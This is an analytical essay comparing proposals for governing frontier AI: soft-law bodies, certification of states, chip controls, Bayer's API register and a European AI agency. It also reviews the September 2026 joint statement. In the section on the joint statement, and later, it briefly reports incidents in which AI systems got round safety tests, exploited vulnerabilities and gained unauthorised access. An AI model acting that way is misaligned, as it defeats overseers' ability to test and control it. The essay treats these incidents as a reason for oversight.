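Erdélyi and Goldsmith make the least demanding proposal. Their International Artificial Intelligence Organization would start with soft law and advice to policymakers, so states could join without accepting binding obligations or inspectors.

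They point out that hard law makes a promise more credible than soft law does, because breaking it has worse consequences, and spares the parties from constantly renegotiating. Abbott and Snidal, whose definitions they use, made the classic case for soft law: states can agree on it sooner, give up less sovereignty, and change it when they learn more. Being able to change the rules mattered for AI in 2018, when few lawmakers could have said what a good safety test would look like, and it still matters, as the Act's fixed compute threshold shows.

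Erdélyi and Goldsmith also argue for including companies and academics from the start, because regulators lack the expertise and resources to manage a subject like AI alone. Even after a formal vote, rules may remain symbolic if the people who have to follow them do not regard them as legitimate. Drafting standards with those who will use them should help with both problems, although companies may also use their seats to weaken the standards.

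Soft law can later shape binding rules. A non-binding OECD recommendation helped to shape the AI Act, which applies to companies in 27 countries and closely follows the OECD's definition of an "AI system". Governments have also partly adopted the alternative to a new body that Erdélyi and Goldsmith suggested. The Global Partnership on AI, one of the groupings they thought might take on the role, merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

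The design works best where states want the same thing and only need to agree on how to do it, as with definitions, test methods and reporting formats, where nobody gains much by cheating. If regulation is a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary standard does not change any state's incentives. Eight years after the first version of the proposal, there are many shared principles on AI but still no international body that can check whether a frontier developer follows them.

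### Certifying states and shutting out the rest

Trager and colleagues propose a body with almost the same name, the International AI Organization, but with much more leverage. It would certify states and leave companies to national regulators, a scheme they call jurisdictional certification. The scheme covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. They expect the serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most frontier development takes place, and think military arms control would take much longer to negotiate.

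The model comes from international bodies in other industries that do not need enforcement powers of their own because others act on their findings. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise aviation, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall short. The International Maritime Organization sets standards for ships, and ports can detain vessels that do not meet them. The Financial Action Task Force names countries with weak rules against money laundering, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

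Under the scheme for AI, states would agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier models, and each government would write them into its own law and supervise its own companies. The organisation would check whether each government does this properly and grant or refuse a certificate. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states the specialised chips and other inputs that AI developers need.

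Governments are usually tempted to let others bear the cost of international sanctions. A government may support a trade ban in principle but hope that its own exporters can carry on. Trager and colleagues want to counter this by making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification after some lead time. If Canada were certified and kept trading freely with an uncertified state, it would lose its own certificate and face the same restrictions. A government that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would then have to persuade many others to do the same.

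Certifying states rather than companies would also reduce the risk of one state using an inspection to steal another's AI technology, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter the offices of companies like OpenAI or DeepSeek. National regulators can also react faster than an international body when a company breaks a rule. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. The board would include frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society, so that no one group could easily use the organisation for its own ends.

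The weak point is that a government can pass an audit and still miss a dangerous product. The US aviation regulator was among the most respected in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A good regulator could also miss a dangerous frontier model, and an organisation that audits only the regulator would probably find out afterwards.

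The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can see where a chip comes from but not whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car. A ban on access to the models would be easier to enforce and would still hurt a developer that wanted foreign customers. The import ban might also violate world trade law, which generally forbids such bans but allows exceptions for purposes such as security and the protection of life or health. Trager and colleagues discuss the question in an appendix, but no trade tribunal has ruled on a ban of this kind.

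The force of the penalty also depends on which countries join. Losing access to a bloc with most of the world's AI market would be a serious threat. If the United States stayed outside, the members would have to give up American models and every product made with them, and might well suffer more than the United States. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group of countries may have to start, with others joining later. They proposed setting milestones at a summit and finishing the structure within six months of it. The Bletchley summit took place two months after the September 2023 version of their report, and the governments there did not found an agency.

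### An agency backed by control of chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases his plan on hardware. The most advanced chips are expensive and scarce, and only a few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield therefore thinks that frontier AI may be easier to control than nuclear material, at least in this respect, and that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies.

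The plan starts with national law. Governments would use a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run as of September 2024. A developer planning to exceed it would have to notify its government and describe its security. Later, the government could require a risk assessment before training and, eventually, its approval to start training and to release the model. Belfield compares this with the safety case that an operator must make before running a nuclear power plant. A company that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate the chips it needed.

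Belfield accepts that compute is only a proxy for danger, but by the time anyone can test a finished model, someone may already have stolen or misused it. The compute threshold also spares smaller companies from the extra duties.

Belfield calls a threshold of 10^26 FLOP an emerging standard, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower. GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by his figures, would exceed the EU's threshold but not the higher one. He thinks the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, a ten-thousandfold increase since GPT-4's release in 2023, or nearly fourfold a year. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier in late 2024 would be about fourteen times too low by late 2026. Belfield wants the figure to rise over time so that it catches only a few systems. If states wrote it into a treaty, they would need to let the agency change it without renegotiating the whole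 text.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Like the IAEA, it would have two missions, to spread the benefits of the technology and to develop and monitor safeguards against its misuse. Belfield would let it grow in stages from institutions that already exist:

1. Governments run the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. They develop the network of AI safety institutes, in which the EU's AI Office takes part.
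3. They agree on safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency starts to monitor whether states comply.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The agency's main leverage would come from a second agreement, which Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement and compares to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would first get a unique identity in a register. States would then track who held it and carry out random audits, and manufacturers might later build checks into the chips themselves. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a chip register, whereas Belfield's plan depends on one.

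Chips are easier to count than products "made with AI", so this penalty is more practical than a general import ban. But it works only while no state outside the agreement can make comparable chips, and it builds on American export controls that China has strong reasons to resent. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together in a public-private partnership. This would not make the scheme look more neutral, since his plan for the partnership puts agreements with adversaries last.

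Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivated" if better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, made giant data centres less important. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The IAEA developed at that speed, but frontier AI has changed a great deal in the two years since he wrote.

### How the designs compare

The table shows the main tasks of each proposed body and, for comparison, those of the institution in the September 2026 joint statement, discussed below. A dash means that the function is not a main task.

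| Function | Organisation starting with soft law | Certification of states | AI agency and chip agreement | Institution in the joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Yes, as advice to policymakers | – | Left to existing expert reports | – |
| Standards | Yes, voluntary at first | Yes, minimum rules for national regulators | Yes, as safeguards | Yes |
| Incident exchange | – | – | – | Asked of governments, not of the institution |
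| Model testing | – | By national regulators | By national AI safety institutes | Asked of companies and independent evaluators |
| Inspection | – | Of states; of companies if a state asks | Of data centres, at a late stage | "Enable verification" |
| Certification | – | Of states | Of states | – |
| Emergency convening | – | – | – | Yes |
| Joint research | – | – | Promoted by the agency; training runs in a separate US-led project | – |
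| Sharing benefits | – | Yes, by this or another body | Yes | Asked of governments, not of the institution |
| Trade penalties | – | Import bans and export controls | Export controls on chips | – |

In both designs with penalties, the agency makes a finding and member states impose the penalties through their own trade laws. This keeps the agency small and makes it easier to accept, but its decisions then depend on national or EU laws for their force.

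### The joint statement of September 2026

Governments have not adopted any of these designs. The closest they have come is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September 2026 and the Dutch government a day later. According to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated the call.

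The leaders begin with recent cases in which AI systems got round safety tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution.

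In the official text from the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders propose that this institution "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors or just publishing methods for others to use. The leaders do not mention certificates or penalties. They also call for "mandatory" testing without saying who would make it mandatory. In the EU, Article 55 already obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but elsewhere this would take new laws.

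The emergency task goes beyond all three academic designs. It also relies on a capability threshold, while the EU's and Belfield's thresholds measure computing power. Finding out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires testing, and unless the testing happens during training, governments might meet only after the dangerous model exists. The leaders do not say which capabilities should count.

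Press reports disagree on how many countries signed. The official list at launch has 22 names, but one is von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, and two are Finnish, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. That leaves 20 countries:

- eight EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- four other European countries, counting Türkiye: Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye
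- eight from other regions: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries in the version that appeared the next day. Another country may have joined overnight, since the statement was open to new signatures, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

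The absences matter more than the exact total. The United States and China, whose companies develop most frontier models, did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, India or Japan. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds South Korea to the list and warns against reading a missing signature as opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for example, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reports. Britain, France and Japan also later signed the more cautious Paris Declaration.

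UN Secretary-General Guterres also pressed for more than voluntary cooperation. On 22 September he called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to the Xinhua report *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The list of signatories shows a division within the EU. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed exploring an international institution, but 19 of the 27 member states, including France, Italy and Poland, had not signed at launch. Her signature expresses the Commission's political support and does not commit those governments to a treaty, a budget or inspections.

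## The case for a narrow organisation launched by the EU

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2026), the Hungarian law scholar Judit Bayer calls for the EU to launch an organisation solely to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. It could start without a treaty, so it would not have to wait for many governments to agree. Its power would come from contracts covering the interfaces through which customers use the most capable models.

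### Why the mandate is so small

Most of the reasoning is in an earlier version of the plan, *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025). Bayer thinks states' disagreements about AI depend on how liberal their governments are and whether they put corporate interests or social well-being first. The United States and Western Europe are close on the first but far apart on the second. An agreement that takes sides on either will lose some states.

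She therefore starts from "level zero", a goal any government could share. The aim is to keep AI from destroying civilisation or a large part of it, whether the system escapes control or someone misuses it. She compares the threat to an alien invasion, which might make governments set aside their feuds. She leaves privacy, bias, market regulation and jobs out of the mandate because she sees no prospect of global agreement on them. The founding text would not mention human rights either. Members could add optional agreements on such subjects later.

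This is a sensible way to start negotiations, and it is close to what Amodei proposed to the Security Council. But a narrow mandate can still be controversial. Bayer lists strategic disinformation and military automation as sources of existential danger, and governments disagree about those at least as much as about privacy. Bengio's list of catastrophic risks includes the concentration of power, which some governments would not want an international body to examine.

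In 2025 she also argued that governments would give up little by compromising because the threat was distant. That is harder to argue after the incidents of summer 2026. Governments now have a stronger reason to agree, but they would also give up more, because safety rules would affect models that companies are about to sell.

Bayer concludes the earlier essay by arguing that if states cannot trust each other even on this, some of them must be planning to use autonomous AI against their adversaries. That doesn't follow, because in an assurance game states with no such plans can still fail to reach a deal if they doubt their rivals.

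### Members, rules and emergencies

States, companies, researchers and civil society groups would have equal representation. States bring legitimacy and can enforce decisions, while companies control the infrastructure. Bayer also expects companies to agree on technical standards faster than hostile governments would, and would rather have companies lobby from an official seat than in private.

The founding principles would be short and cover transparency, non-malicious deployment and minimum standards for reducing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas. Industries or regional groups, such as the EU or Southeast Asia's ASEAN, could agree on stricter rules as long as these stayed compatible with the global ones on traceability and accountability.

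A Rapid-Response Operative Body and a Scientific Crisis Board, both able to meet within hours, would handle emergencies. They would respond to signs that a system was acting against its developers' intentions or that someone was using it maliciously. Bayer does not specify what they could order anyone to do.

She borrows from four existing organisations:

- **ICANN**, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet addresses. It has power over companies through private contracts.
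- **IEEE**, an engineers' association, writes voluntary standards by consensus, and whole industries adopt them.
- **The IAEA** monitors states and can escalate a problem to the UN.
- **The World Trade Organization (WTO)** settles disputes through binding rulings with economic consequences.

She concludes from comparing them that the quick, flexible bodies usually cannot compel anyone, while those with enforcement tools become slow and political, so she wants a hybrid of the two. The WTO is the hardest of the four to borrow from, because its rulings depend on a treaty and on members' willingness to impose tariffs. It lost its ability to hear appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

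### Control through the interface

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program use another. An insurer that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model never holds the model itself. Its software sends each question, with an access key that identifies the insurer, to OpenAI's servers through the API and receives an answer.

Bayer chose APIs after looking at what makes international bodies effective. Those that control something others need, such as the loans of the International Monetary Fund, can compel cooperation. She rejects the control of chips or training, on which Belfield's plan depends, because she expects restrictions to drive development underground, as Prohibition did with alcohol in the United States. Anyone can create an API, so the bottleneck would have to be a legal one. It would work roughly like this:

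1. The organisation keeps a central register of the APIs that give access to high-risk models.
2. A provider signs a contract in which it accepts the basic standards and agrees to enforce them against its own customers.
3. The organisation certifies the API and keeps checking compliance, for instance through audits.
4. The API gets an address in a new internet domain, .aiapi, which customers and automated tools can recognise.
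5. If a provider or customer breaks the principles, the organisation can strike the API from the register, revoke access keys or put the offender on a public list.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways of governing AI models while people use them and found that commercial technology already exists to support fifteen. For example, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all restrict access to identified customers.

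Control at this point can also catch dangers that a training-compute threshold misses. A developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it spends more computation on each answer. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be well below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

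### A company that breaks the rules

Suppose a developer called Halden offers a frontier model at halden.aiapi. Its contract requires it to screen customers and report dangerous misuse. A national AI safety institute investigating attacks on several power grids finds that the attackers used Halden's model. The institute alerts the organisation, whose rapid-response body meets that evening and asks Halden to suspend the attackers' access key. Halden does so within minutes.

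Auditors then discover that Halden's monitoring had flagged this customer three weeks earlier and that managers had ignored the warning because the account was profitable. Halden appeals and loses. The organisation removes Halden from the register, deletes its .aiapi address and publishes its name.

The next morning the model is still running on Halden's servers. The company tells its customers to use an address on its own website instead, which means changing a line or two of configuration. Some customers leave because they want a certified supplier. The others stay unless a government bans the service or a cloud provider refuses to host it.

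Suspending the customer works well as long as Halden cooperates, but removing Halden itself may achieve little. Bayer presents the register as a way to avoid state coercion and treaty ratification. But in the 2025 version she leaves enforcement to member states and suggests building the rules into cloud contracts. Without that kind of support, the penalty would only be bad publicity.

### Why ICANN is a difficult model

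ICANN has leverage because the internet needs one common directory, whereas an AI model works just as well outside a register. If two computers disagreed about where an internet address leads, messages would go to the wrong place, so a company that drops out of the directory becomes unreachable for most users.

ICANN could not police the new .aiapi domain itself. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, it may not regulate services that use internet addresses, and it has no regulatory authority from any government. In *A critical and timely question*, Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, calls it "pretty laissez-faire" and says it leaves most rules to the registry that runs each domain. A registry can be strict, and .edu, for example, is only for educational institutions. Bayer's organisation would therefore have to run .aiapi and do the checking itself.

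It is also too late to apply for a new top-level domain for now. ICANN accepts applications only in occasional rounds (Nemethi, 2026, *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*). The latest round, the first since 2012, closed on 12 August 2026, and nobody knows when the next will open. The organisation could instead issue addresses under an ordinary domain, which would work the same way but be less visible.

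A similar project is already under way. The Agent Community, a group of nearly 30,000 people and organisations that build or operate AI agents, has applied to run .agent. Everyone who registered a name under .agent would have to accept responsibility for the agents operating under that name. Dyson, who advises the group, wrote in the spring that none of the biggest AI companies had endorsed it. By October the group had twelve competitors for .agent, including OpenAI, Meta and Google.

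The same companies want their own top-level domains. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* lists applications by OpenAI for .openai and .chatgpt and by Anthropic for .claude. Google's registry company applied for .gemini and .api. These applications suggest that the companies would rather own their addresses than get them from a body that can take them away, but protecting a brand is an ordinary reason to apply, so they don't prove that the companies would reject a shared register.

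### What the register would miss

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on their own hardware, and there is no access key to revoke. Bayer accepts that people could also use unregistered or cloned APIs, or run models in closed systems. She replies that companies increasingly offer powerful models through APIs rather than as downloads, so the register would still cover many of them, and that the domain's visibility would put pressure on the rest. In 2025 she added that API control would make malicious attacks considerably harder.

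This is a fair answer for attackers who rely on commercial services, but a much weaker one for capable attackers. Ansari found no mechanism that would be adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs models itself. A dishonest provider could also certify one model and secretly serve another. A cryptographic certificate attached to each answer could expose the switch, but Ansari lists this among the methods that need roughly five to ten more years of research.

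Models used only inside a company are a more serious gap, because losing control of an AI system is one of the main dangers the organisation is supposed to prevent. Removing dangerous customers would not have stopped the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during testing. The organisation could write conditions on internal testing into its contracts and withdraw certification from companies that broke them, but it would then need auditors inside the laboratories, which would make it more like the agencies with inspection powers.

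Monitoring would also raise privacy questions. Tracing misuse requires records of what each user asked a model, and Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more directly than monitoring training does. An organisation with no mandate on privacy would still have to decide how long providers keep these records and which governments may see them.

### Safeguards against capture

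An organisation is "captured" when it starts to serve the interests it should be overseeing. Bayer worries that powerful states and leading AI companies could capture the organisation, and that small countries and civil society could lose their say. She would have it publish decisions, audit results and records of who influenced them. States could veto the founding standards but not individual enforcement decisions, and companies would help to regulate APIs but could not define the risk categories alone. Seats would rotate, anyone could nominate members of working groups, and those affected could comment and appeal.

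Publicity should make it harder to do favours in secret, although the organisation could hardly publish an audit that explained how to get a pathogen recipe out of a model. Equal seats offer less protection than they seem to, because a large developer can send far more specialists to a working group than a charity can. Dyson recalls that ICANN's committee for ordinary internet users struggled to involve many of them.

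States could also get around the limit on their veto. If the organisation suspended an American developer, the US government could order the company to keep operating. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* describes a similar problem for the internet's institutions, which remain formally intact while governments increasingly exercise power through security policy and criminal law.

### Is the EU neutral enough?

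Bayer wants the EU to convene the founders because it has regulatory experience and a large market, and because she thinks others trust it more than the United States or China. Polling partly supports her. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53 per cent of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, against 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

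In the countries surveyed outside the EU, a median of 48 per cent trusted the EU. Majorities trusted it in Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia, Australia and Canada, but about a third or fewer did in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. Americans were almost evenly split, with 43 per cent trusting it and 40 per cent not. Pew did not survey China.

People can trust the EU to regulate well without regarding it as neutral. The companies that would have to sign up are the ones the Commission supervises and may soon investigate. They might welcome a forum where they have a formal vote, or they might suspect that whatever they disclose there will end up in a Commission case file. The EU would need to keep the organisation's staff and records separate from the AI Office's.

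Bayer tries to make the EU more acceptable by asking it not to export its values. That could cause problems within the EU, because its treaty requires human rights to guide its foreign policy. She replies that preventing a catastrophe already fits the EU's human-centred approach. The EU belongs to the WTO, whose founding agreement covers trade and not human rights, so a charter that omits human rights is possible. Members of the European Parliament would probably object to one, though.

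Others also want to bring governments together on AI. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, saw the UN's July meetings in Geneva as a chance to begin building a global agency, days after Altman had proposed a forum led by the United States. China has its World AI Cooperation Organisation, and the EU would have to explain to the governments that signed up for it why they should join another body.

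## The case for a European AI agency first

Bayer proposes that the EU start recruiting members for a new organisation immediately. Other authors think the EU should first finish building its own institutions. The EU could create an agency through its own legislation, and once the agency had staff and experience, it could lend both to an international body.

The idea of a European AI agency is older than the AI Act. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to create an EU agency for robotics and AI. The Commission saw no need for one and appointed a group of expert advisers instead, as Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) recount in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*.

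### The SHERPA terms of reference

Stahl and colleagues worked in SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI. They wrote terms of reference for an agency, a document that fixes its purpose, tasks and structure. They started from their own legal analysis and tested the draft in five steps during 2020:

1. In March, 13 of the roughly 30 members of the project's stakeholder board discussed whether AI needed a new regulator at all. The board's members came from industry, civil society, policy and research.
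2. In June, five experts met as a focus group, and nine invited participants filled in a questionnaire.
3. The team revised the draft after comparing it with the plans of the Commission and the Parliament and with the remits of existing EU bodies.
4. In August and September, ten experts commented on it in interviews.
5. The stakeholder board and other interested people gave feedback on the near-final version.

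The meetings and interviews were a sensible way to find out what might work in practice. But they involved fewer than thirty people, all chosen by the project, so they cannot show how widely experts supported an agency.

The agency would be independent but have mainly soft-law powers. Its thirteen functions include advising legislators, proposing red lines, developing criteria for risk assessment, alerting authorities to risks to life and health, and promoting the EU's approach abroad. The Commission would sit on the management board without a vote, whereas under its own 2021 plan it would chair an AI Board of national representatives. SHERPA's *European Agency for AI*, a summary of the recommendation, calls for guaranteed funding and an early start, if necessary as a pilot.

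This agency would be weak by today's standards. Its listed functions do not include the power to fine anyone, whereas the Commission can now fine a developer and demand access to its model. Stahl and colleagues were also writing about AI in general, at a time when the draft AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models.

### What became of the Parliament's AI Office

Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who steered the AI Act through the Parliament as its rapporteurs, came closer to getting an agency into law. In November 2022 they proposed replacing the AI Board with an AI Office that would have its own legal personality, funding and staff. The office would be independent but accountable to the Parliament and the Council, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*. It would support enforcement and settle disputes over cross-border cases. Competition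 Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* notes that conservative members and some governments had already resisted any AI enforcement agency.

The plan was scaled back in stages. Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's 2023 text still included an AI Office to support the law's implementation. By that November, according to IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023), members were discussing an office that would oversee enforcement while EU countries carried out its tasks. On 24 January 2024 the Commission created the AI Office by its own decision, within its own administration. The office kept the rapporteurs' name for it but did not get the planned separate legal personality. The AI Board was also kept.

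In one respect, the final law centralised supervision more than the rapporteurs had proposed. After the release of ChatGPT, legislators added rules for general-purpose models and had the Commission supervise their developers directly.

The AI Act leaves open whether the EU should have an AI agency. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) calls for a proposal before then.

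### Is the AI Office enough?

Georgios Pavlidis, a legal scholar at Neapolis University Pafos in Cyprus, has argued for an agency both before and after the AI Act. In *Guardians of the Digital Frontier*, Pavlidis (2024) compared three arrangements. The EU could harmonise the rules and leave supervision to national authorities, add an advisory board to coordinate those authorities, or create an agency that supervises some companies itself. He preferred the agency because national authorities might differ in quality even under the same rules. His model was banking, where the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the most important banks since 2014 and national authorities supervise the rest.

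He wrote that paper before negotiators finished the AI Act, which gives him much of what he wanted by dividing supervision between the Commission and national authorities. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis (2025) therefore asks whether a stronger agency is still warranted. Pavlidis explores how such an agency could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and foster international cooperation, and argues that it would also serve the EU's technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers.

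A larger AI Office could also deliver many of these benefits, but it cannot be independent of the Commission while it remains part of it. The case for a separate agency therefore depends heavily on how valuable that independence is.

### What independence would change

The Commission negotiates trade with the United States and also enforces EU law against American companies. Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and Koomen, a technology policy analyst, think this invites interference with enforcement. They point out that in 2025, after American tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites press reports that the EU's trade commissioner lobbied to delay a sanction against Google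 for fear of endangering a trade truce.

Neither case concerned the AI Act. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (March 2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, acknowledged that there was no evidence yet that the Commission had wrongly enforced its main digital laws. But it is hard to prove that the Commission should have opened a case when it did not.

Bruegel uses a game to explain why independence might help. Suppose enforcing a rule against an American company is worth 2 to the EU and costs the United States 1, while a tariff war costs each side 3. If the United States convincingly threatens tariffs, the Commission gets −1 by enforcing the rule and 0 by backing down, so it backs down. Now suppose an agency decides and the Commission cannot stop it. The United States loses 1 if it accepts the decision and 4 if it retaliates, so retaliation makes it worse off.

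That works only if the United States has no other way to apply pressure. It could still press EU governments to change the law or cut the agency's budget. It might also threaten governments over investigations they do not control, as it did in January 2026, when the State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over an investigation of X by the regulator Ofcom.

Research on regulators gives some support for making an AI agency independent. One study that Bruegel cites found that competition authorities in 30 OECD countries had better reputations for enforcement if they were formally independent. Another found that formal independence improved enforcement only if governments also gave up control in practice. An EU agency would therefore need secure funding and leaders whom politicians could not easily remove.

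### Money, expertise and foreign counterparts

EU agencies vary widely in size. The table compares the AI Office with the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), the European Medicines Agency, the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), and the Digital Enforcement Agency that Zenner and Koomen propose. Their agency would enforce the AI Act, the EU's main platform laws and, in some cross-border cases, its data laws. The figures for ENISA and the medicines agency are approximate and refer to 2024.

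| Body | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | More than 125, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Commission budget |
| ENISA | A little over 100 | About €26 million a year, mostly from the EU budget |
| European Medicines Agency | About 900 | About €480 million a year, mostly fees from drug companies |
| AMLA | Slightly more than 400 planned | Partly fees from financial firms |
| Proposed Digital Enforcement Agency | 450–500 | EU budget and fees from companies |

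The AI Office total comes from the European Commission, and the figure for its safety unit comes from a *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises. ENISA shows that legal independence does not guarantee a large staff. The medicines agency is bigger largely because companies pay for its work.

The AI Act does not require model developers to pay a supervisory fee. The largest online platforms already pay one under the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. A frontier developer that made a loss would pay nothing under that formula, so a fee for AI companies would need another basis, such as turnover.

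Zenner and Koomen base their agency's size on AMLA's ratio of about ten staff to each company it supervises directly. They expect 10 to 14 companies to fall under the agency's branch for general-purpose models and data processing, and they give that branch 140 posts. That is three and a half times as many as the current AI safety unit has, although the branch would also handle data law. About 350 of the agency's staff would come from the Commission, but that figure includes planned posts that have yet to be filled.

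An agency may also struggle to hire staff. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), slow recruitment, administrative requirements and pressure to balance nationalities have kept posts at the AI Office empty. A separate agency could set its own priorities, but EU agencies generally hire under the same staff rules as the Commission, so it could not simply match a frontier company's salaries. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI governance, experts rated sufficient resources for the AI Office as a high priority. The EU could provide those resources without creating an agency.

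An agency would not necessarily have stronger powers than the Commission. Zenner and Koomen propose transferring the Commission's powers to investigate, inspect and fine to the agency, but the Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk. Developers would face much the same demands, though an executive board, rather than the commissioners, would decide on fines.

Pavlidis (2024) imagines a European AI agency as the EU's voice in developing global standards. Foreign AI safety institutes might share sensitive test results more readily with a technical body that has no part in trade talks. The European Medicines Agency already exchanges confidential information with its American counterpart. But only the Commission can link AI safety to trade or market access, and an agency could not conclude a treaty on the EU's behalf.

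*The case for an EU AI Agency*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, cites the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) as a precedent. Euratom's inspectors were checking civil nuclear material in Europe years before the IAEA began doing so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the two bodies now work together. Euratom is a good precedent for building European capacity first, but a poor one for a separate agency, because its inspectors work for the Commission.

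### How much an agency may decide

EU law limits the decisions an agency can take. The rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, comes from a 1958 case about a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let outside bodies run the scheme, and the Italian steel company Meroni challenged a payment demand. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

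The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. EU legislators had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling during threats to financial stability. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. Britain, then a member state, argued that the power gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court upheld it because the law set conditions for its use and judges could review ESMA's decisions.

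Suppose an EU agency finds that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. If the developer skipped a test that the law clearly requires, the agency can establish the breach and calculate a fine from set criteria, which should be compatible with Meroni. Deciding whether the model is too dangerous to sell is harder, because Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk. The agency would have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits for millions of users, which looks much more like a policy decision.

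Legislators could reduce the problem by defining the test and the result that triggers a restriction. The agency would then apply their criterion, but a fixed criterion could go out of date as quickly as the compute threshold. Bruegel considers the legal risk fairly low for the AI Act because the law mainly regulates products and leaves the enforcer little discretion. This argument is more convincing for documentation duties than for a decision to withdraw a frontier model.

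The European Central Bank is a weak precedent for a European AI agency because the EU treaties establish it and allow governments to give it tasks in banking supervision, but contain no similar provision for AI. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority is a closer precedent, since EU legislators created it by ordinary law and gave it power to fine private companies.

### Cost, delay and duplication

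Member states have been reluctant to pay for new EU bodies. Zenner and Koomen hope to overcome this reluctance by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes, as part of the 2028–2034 budget. The new agency would inherit offices and a working administration. But somebody would still have to run the old programmes, and the EU would need to pass a law founding the new agency, because executive agencies cannot enforce rules against companies.

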